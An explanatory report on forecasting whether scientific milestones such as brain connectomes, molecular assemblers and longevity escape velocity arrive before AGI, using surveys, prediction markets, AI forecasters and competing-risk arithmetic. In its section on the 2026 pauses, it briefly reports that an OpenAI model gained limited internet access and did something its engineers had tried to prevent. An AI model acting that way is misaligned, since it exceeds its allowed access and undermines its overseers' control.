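The two best-known series of expert surveys reveal little about the order, because their questions are mainly about AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording changes such results substantially, as happened when the question was about "full automation" instead.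 Because respondents give different dates for nearly the same event, their answers can't establish whether it will come before or after a brain map.

Every month the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with good forecasting records. Recent rounds covered robotics, security and AI research. The only scientific milestone with published figures is AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In 2025 a quarter of the experts put the chance of this at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

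OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later. If the proof survives the Clay Institute's review, the most sceptical quarter of the panel gave no more than a 30% chance over 15 years to something that happened in about one. But a surprise in mathematics is weak evidence that the panel will also underestimate progress on ageing. The panel also doesn't appear to include a group of neuroscientists or gerontologists who could estimate how long the laboratory work would take.

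*Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025) is a survey that asks experts how likely it is that the first digital minds, meaning computers with experiences of their own, will appear before AGI. The question defines AGI as a system that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The survey also asks participants to guess their own expert group's median answer, which can show whether people with unusual views know their views are unusual. Digital minds would make a poor milestone because there is no agreed test for whether a computer has experiences, but a researcher could ask brain mappers the same question about the mouse connectome.

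### Why a price can stay wrong

Unlikely events in the distant future can stay overpriced in a prediction market because traders gain little by correcting the price. At a price of 32%, a trader who is certain that nobody will build a molecular assembler before 2035 can bet 68 units of play money against it and receive 100 in 2035. That is a gain of 47% over eight and a half years, or less than 5% a year, in a currency that traders can't exchange for cash. A good trader can earn far more on questions that close next month. This weak incentive is a reason to treat 34% for the human brain map and 32% for the assembler as upper limits more than as estimates.

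Forecasts are less reliable when only a few people contribute. Manifold's *Will a human-proven cure for aging that increases life expectancy* stood at 28% in March 2026 after four people had traded. It resolves yes only if peer-reviewed human trials show at least 20 years of extra life expectancy by the end of 2036, and no trial could realistically show that in ten years. On Metaculus, three people answered the question about an insurer-covered test for longevity treatments, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 14% to 85%.

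Having more forecasters improves a Metaculus forecast less than it seems to, because users can see the existing forecast before they enter their own. The 142 people who answered the escape-velocity question were therefore not judging independently. Most of them also probably know more about AI than about gerontology.

A market on whether fusion or AGI comes first could resolve on a disputed claim that AGI has arrived. The question defines AGI as AI that can in theory do any intellectual task a person can, but it includes no test. If the question's creator agreed with Brockman about GPT-6 Astra, the market would already have resolved in favor of AGI. The price therefore reflects both forecasts about technology and guesses about how the creator will interpret the definition.

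Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), the series that includes the life-extension question, also tells forecasters to assume that AGI does not cause human extinction unless a question specifies otherwise. Metaculus forecasters give only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, so by their own estimate the assumption hardly matters.

AI researchers are more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. If 16% were right and such an outcome ruled out life extension, the 65% would fall to about 54%. The two groups answered different questions, though, since the researchers' question had no five-year limit. One trader also pointed out that nobody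 on Manifold has a reason to bet on extinction, because the winners would not be alive to collect.

### What the forecasts are still good for

Despite these faults, the numbers contain information that cost curves and trial data don't. Forecasters have to commit to a definition and a probability, and others can see how the answer changes. Almost everyone on Metaculus expects AGI before uploading. A forecaster who disagrees ought to have a specific reason, such as an unpublished way of scanning brains. The 56% for fusion suggests that neither order should be surprising.

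Manifold says its prices are within four percentage points of the true probability on average. It can calculate that figure only from settled questions, and the site is only a few years old, so the figure can't show how well traders predict events decades away.

AI forecasters may soon make up for the shortage of human ones. They are usually models such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software that guides them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes their state in July 2026. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty short-range questions, an AI came third behind two people. By the blog's extrapolation, the best AIs would score about 31 on Metaculus' scale, compared with 36 for top professionals, and would catch up within about six months.

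Some of their answers on longer-range questions look reasonable. The blog asked one AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, for $8, and gave a 7% chance. Its reasons included the large number of cold viruses, the time that trials and approval take, and the likelihood that few people would bother with a daily nasal spray. A second company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that any of the three is right. The two AIs may also share training data and read many of the same pages.

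The record is much thinner for strange, distant events, which include most of the milestones here. The same two AI forecasters put the probability of a treaty between the United States and China that would slow AI down and verify compliance through data centres at 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author hopes for such a treaty and didn't change his mind, partly because he thinks the question lies outside what AI forecasters are known to be good at. He admits that rejecting the first answer he disliked looks bad. He also points out that AI specialists have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters.

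For questions about order, AI forecasters have one clear advantage over markets. If AGI comes, nobody can settle a bet on when brain mappers would have finished a mouse connectome without it. An AI forecaster has no money at stake and can answer the question as intended, in minutes, for every milestone on a list. But nobody could score most of those answers either, so a human forecaster should use them as a check on other evidence and ask which steps the AI predicts will take longest.

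## How to turn the evidence into a probability

A few lines of arithmetic can turn an estimate of how long the slowest steps will take into a probability that a milestone comes before AGI. The arithmetic also shows which part of the estimate deserves the most work, though it can't improve the estimate itself.

### Starting from constant yearly chances

Suppose that, without AGI, people would have even odds of reaching a hypothetical milestone by the end of 2055, 29 years from the end of 2026. Suppose also that AGI has even odds of arriving within six years, by the end of 2032. That is close to the July median on Metaculus for the "first general AI system", though the October median was about two years earlier.

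An event's hazard rate is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. The simplest model keeps both hazard rates constant and assumes that neither event affects the other. An event with a median wait of *x* years then has a hazard rate of about 0.69/*x*, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. When the first of the two events arrives, the chance that it is the milestone equals the milestone's share of the combined hazard. If *a* is the median wait for AGI, then

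chance that the milestone comes first = (0.69/*x*) / (0.69/*x* + 0.69/*a*) = *a* / (*a* + *x*)

For the invented milestone, this is 6/35, or 17%. If the median date for AGI is 24 years away (2050, from the Forecasting Research Institute panel), it is 24/53, or 45%. With the October median of four years, it is 12%.

A constant hazard rate is a tolerable approximation for AGI. With the October median, it would put the middle half of the forecast between mid-2028 and late 2034. The forecasters' own range ran from March 2028 to October 2036, giving somewhat more weight to late dates. The approximation is often terrible for the milestone. It gives the invented milestone a 2.4% chance of arriving next year, even if finishing it requires a ten-year trial that nobody has started.

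### Adding a minimum duration and help from AI

Suppose the milestone can't arrive for 15 years but its median stays at 29 years, so the median wait after those 15 years is 14. For the milestone to come first, AGI must not arrive during the first 15 years, and the milestone must then arrive before AGI. If AGI's median is six years, the chance of the first is 2^(−15/6), or 18%, and the chance of the second is then 6/(6 + 14), or 30%. Multiplying the two gives a 5% chance that the milestone comes first. If AGI's median is 24 years, the two chances are 65% and 63%, and the product is 41%.

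AI short of AGI may help people reach the milestone. If it doubles the milestone's hazard rate from the start, the median wait falls from 29 years to 14.5. Without a minimum duration, the chance that the milestone comes before AGI is then 6/20.5, or about 29%, if the median wait for AGI is 6 years, and 24/38.5, or about 62%, if it is 24 years.

| Assumptions about the milestone | AGI's median 6 years away | AGI's median 24 years away |
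|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, 29-year median | 17% | 45% |
| Nothing possible for 15 years, same median | 5% | 41% |
| No minimum, hazard rate doubled | 29% | 62% |
| Nothing possible for 15 years, hazard rate doubled after that | 8% | 50% |

In every row, the date of AGI matters more than either change to the milestone. If AGI is likely to be early, the minimum duration is the more important of the two changes, because it removes more than two thirds of the milestone's chances. Faster progress after year 15 recovers little of that, because AGI has usually arrived by then. Cutting the minimum from 15 years to 10 would raise the 5% to 9%, slightly more than the doubling does. If AGI is likely to be late, the minimum hardly matters, but the speed-up matters a good deal.

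### Why a published date is usually the wrong input

The most common error is to look up a median date for the milestone and use it as *x*. An expert asked when scientists will map a human brain considers every future, including those where AGI arrives in 2032 and does most of the mapping. Even an excellent forecast of this kind therefore doesn't estimate when the map would be finished without AGI.

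Suppose a milestone has a median wait of 60 years without AGI, but only ten more years once AGI exists. If the median wait for AGI is six years, the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached within about 17 years, so a careful forecaster would publish a date of 2043. Putting 17 into the formula would give a 6/23, or 26%, chance that the milestone comes before AGI. The correct input is 60, the wait without AGI, which gives 6/66, or 9%.

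Forecasts of mind uploading probably have this problem. If AGI is four years away, the published median date for human brain emulation would imply an 8% chance that emulation comes first, but Metaculus users who answered that question directly put the chance at 0.5%.

Medical statisticians call a similar problem competing risks: a patient may die of something else before a cancer returns. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) distinguishes the risk of an event when a competing event can still happen from the risk if the competing event were eliminated. Forecasters of milestones have to make the same distinction. In medicine the competing event is often death, which rules out the other event, whereas AGI is more likely to speed the milestone up. Confusing the two risks therefore usually makes the milestone look more likely to come before AGI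 than it is.

Even with records of thousands of patients, nobody can work out how long each event would have taken on its own without assuming how the two waits are related. Nobody can test that assumption from the records, as *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) and *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (2026) both explain. For AGI there will be only one history to look at. The date a milestone would be reached without AGI therefore has to come from reasoning about details of the work, such as the cost of proofreading or the length of a trial.

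An interviewer could ask a brain mapper: "Suppose an effective treaty stops anyone from building AGI, but specialised AI keeps improving and research budgets grow as they do now. By what year would there be a 50% chance of a finished map?" The question needs these conditions because a respondent who imagines that a nuclear war prevented AGI will give a much later date, and one who imagines that all AI has stood still will leave out tools that people would have.

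Forecasters who find that world too artificial can estimate yearly chances instead. For 2035, say, they assume that neither event has happened before the year begins and estimate the chance that each comes first during that year. Suppose the answers are 10% for the milestone and 15% for AGI, every year. The milestone then has a 10% chance of coming first in the first year. There is a 75% chance that neither happens that year, so the second year adds 7.5%, and so on. The total over all years is 40%. The yearly chances can vary, so a forecaster can set the milestone's to zero until a trial could have finished.

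This method also makes it easier to take a delay into account. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2035, AI development has probably met an obstacle, and the chance that AGI arrives that year may be lower than it looked in 2026.

### Causes that move both dates

The simple formula treats the two events as independent, but war, recession, research funding and the price of computing power affect both. A boom in science that halved both median waits would leave the probability at 17%, because 3/17.5 equals 6/35.

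A minimum duration breaks this symmetry because some steps, such as waiting for mice to age, don't go faster in a boom. The milestone with the 15-year minimum has a 5% chance of coming before AGI. If a boom halves both the wait for AGI and the part of the milestone's wait that comes after the minimum, that chance drops to 1%. If a slump doubles both, it rises to 13%. Milestones with a lot of serial time are therefore more likely to come before AGI if everything else goes slowly.

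Most shocks affect some fields more than others. A war over Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories would hurt AI companies far more than a laboratory testing drugs on mice. A cut in public research budgets would hurt the laboratory more.

Dependence also matters within a milestone, when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps it needs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that protein barcodes work throughout a mouse brain, and a 40% chance that somebody pays for the whole map. Multiplying gives 20%. But funders are more likely to pay if the barcodes work, and if success raises the chance of funding to 70%, the chance of both is 35%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies a series of such probabilities, and a commenter objected that the steps depend on each other. The reply was that each probability already assumed success in the earlier steps, and that the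 46% for chip production, for example, would otherwise have been much lower. This is the right way to multiply, but it is hard to imagine each success vividly enough to adjust the next probability properly.

### What the pauses of 2026 change

A pause in AI development gives other goals more time to finish first. AI companies slowed some of their work several times in 2026:

- In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.
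- In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited internet access, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.
- On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January. Smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the company may extend the delay.

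Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

These measures would delay AGI very little, according to estimates from the AI Futures Project's model in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The six-week pretraining delay would push dangerous capabilities back by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. A 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay that automation by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of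 wide distributions, and they depend on a model in which AI soon does most AI research.

Even a five-month delay to AGI would raise the invented milestone's probability of coming first only from 17% to 18%. A ten-year halt to progress towards AGI would raise it to 35%, or from 5% to 17% with the 15-year minimum. If the halt also froze specialised AI tools, and so halved the milestone's hazard rate for those ten years, the probability would rise from 17% to 26% instead of 35%. A forecaster therefore has to know which tools a pause covers.

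Nobody has agreed to a halt of that length. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with China's cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it down instead. A forecaster should therefore give a long halt a modest probability and work out that case separately. A 10% chance of a ten-year halt raises the probability for the milestone with a minimum from 5% to about 6.5%.

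News of a pause can also be a reason to expect AGI sooner. OpenAI stopped training in September because a model had done something its engineers had tried to prevent. That same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave rapid recent progress as one of his reasons for slowing down. A forecaster who pushes back the predicted date of AGI by the length of each pause, without considering why the companies paused, could easily move it in the wrong direction.

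OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit might not change the date of AGI, since most definitions require only human-level ability, but it could slow what AI does for science afterwards. It would move the published dates of many milestones without much affecting which of them come before AGI.

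### Four worked examples

A goal that may be impossible needs one more number. Statisticians use "cure models" when some patients will never have the event they are studying. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) notes that a patient may be immune to one event and still exposed to the others. A molecular assembler could be like that, with no chance of ever arriving while AGI still can. If *f* is the chance that the goal is feasible, *m* the minimum duration and *w* the median wait after that minimum, then

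chance that the milestone comes first = *f* × 2^(−*m*/*a*) × *a* / (*a* + *w*)

A goal with a 25% chance of being feasible has no median date, because the probability of reaching it never rises to 50%. Anyone who gives a median date for it must mean the median if the goal is feasible.

The inputs below are assumptions, chosen to cover views an informed person might hold. The medians are conditional on the goal being feasible and AGI never arriving, but they take into account help from specialised AI.

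| Milestone and case | Feasible | Minimum | Median without AGI | First if AGI's median is 6 years | First if AGI's median is 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome, hopeful | 100% | 3 years | 5 years | 53% | 85% |
| Mouse connectome, doubtful | 100% | 6 years | 17 years | 18% | 58% |
| Human connectome, hopeful | 100% | 10 years | 20 years | 12% | 53% |
| Human connectome, doubtful | 100% | 20 years | 40 years | 2% | 31% |
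| Molecular assembler, hopeful | 25% | 10 years | 50 years | 1% | 7% |
| Molecular assembler, doubtful | 5% | 20 years | 120 years | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Escape velocity in one country, hopeful | 90% | 15 years | 40 years | 3% | 29% |
| Escape velocity in one country, doubtful | 50% | 25 years | 100 years | 0.2% | 6% |

For a map of the mouse brain, the hopeful case takes E11 Bio's target of 2029 and allows a two-year overrun, while the doubtful case counts Wellcome's 17 years from now. The hopeful case gives about a 40% chance of a map by June 2031. Even that is below the 58% chance Metaculus users gave an exascale connectome by then, although an exascale connectome is a large volume of mapped tissue and need not be a complete, proofread mouse brain.

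In the hopeful case for a human connectome, the table uses ten years as the minimum instead of the median, because someone still has to cut the cost and then raise billions of dollars. Some people would find this too pessimistic. The preprint *How to obtain a complete human connectome at synaptic resolution* (2026) claims there is a route within the next decade, and *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* treats the 2030s as a reasonable hope if all goes well. The doubtful case assumes that costs keep halving only about every five years.

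The feasibility figures for the assembler come from the 2022 nanotechnology forecast, which gave factories of Drexler's kind a 5% to 25% chance of being possible. Its median of 2110 for advanced nanotechnology may already include futures where AI develops the technology, so the doubtful case uses a later date. Little evidence supports either wait for the assembler, or the waits for escape velocity. The minimum wait for escape velocity allows time for a trial and then for treating most of a population.

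The estimated probability that the mouse connectome comes before AGI ranges from 18% to 85%, depending on the inputs, so anyone sure of the order must also be sure of the inputs. The range for the human connectome is even wider in relative terms, mostly because of the date assumed for AGI. For the assembler, even optimistic inputs and a late AGI give only 7%, and several inputs would have to change at once to make it likely to come first.

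A forecaster undecided between the two AGI dates should average the two percentages in the same row, not the dates. For the hopeful human case, weighting the percentages equally gives 32%, whereas putting the average wait of 15 years into the formula gives 38%.

The wording of a milestone can affect its probability as much as the science does. One of the forecasting questions dates escape velocity to the first dose of a successful therapy, which would mostly remove the 15-year minimum. Setting that minimum to zero and keeping the later wait at 25 years would raise the hopeful estimate from 3% to 17%.

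### Questions to put to any such prediction

- What exactly has to happen for the milestone to count as finished, and who decides?
- Which definition of AGI does the forecast use? A test that includes robotics can hold up the official date after a system can already do all purely intellectual work, as *Forecasting AGI* points out.
- What is holding the milestone back now: thinking, throughput, serial time or feasibility? If someone cites a new AI model as a reason for an earlier date, they should be able to name the step it shortens.
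- What is the shortest time in which the remaining steps could happen, even with plenty of money and no failures? If AGI is likely within that time, the rest of the milestone's forecast hardly matters.
- When would people finish without AGI, with specialised AI still improving? A forecaster who has only a published median should explain how much of it depends on AGI arriving first.
- What would change the forecaster's mind, and by how much? For the mouse connectome, a good answer might be the price and volume of the largest map published by the end of 2027. "A breakthrough" is too vague to check.
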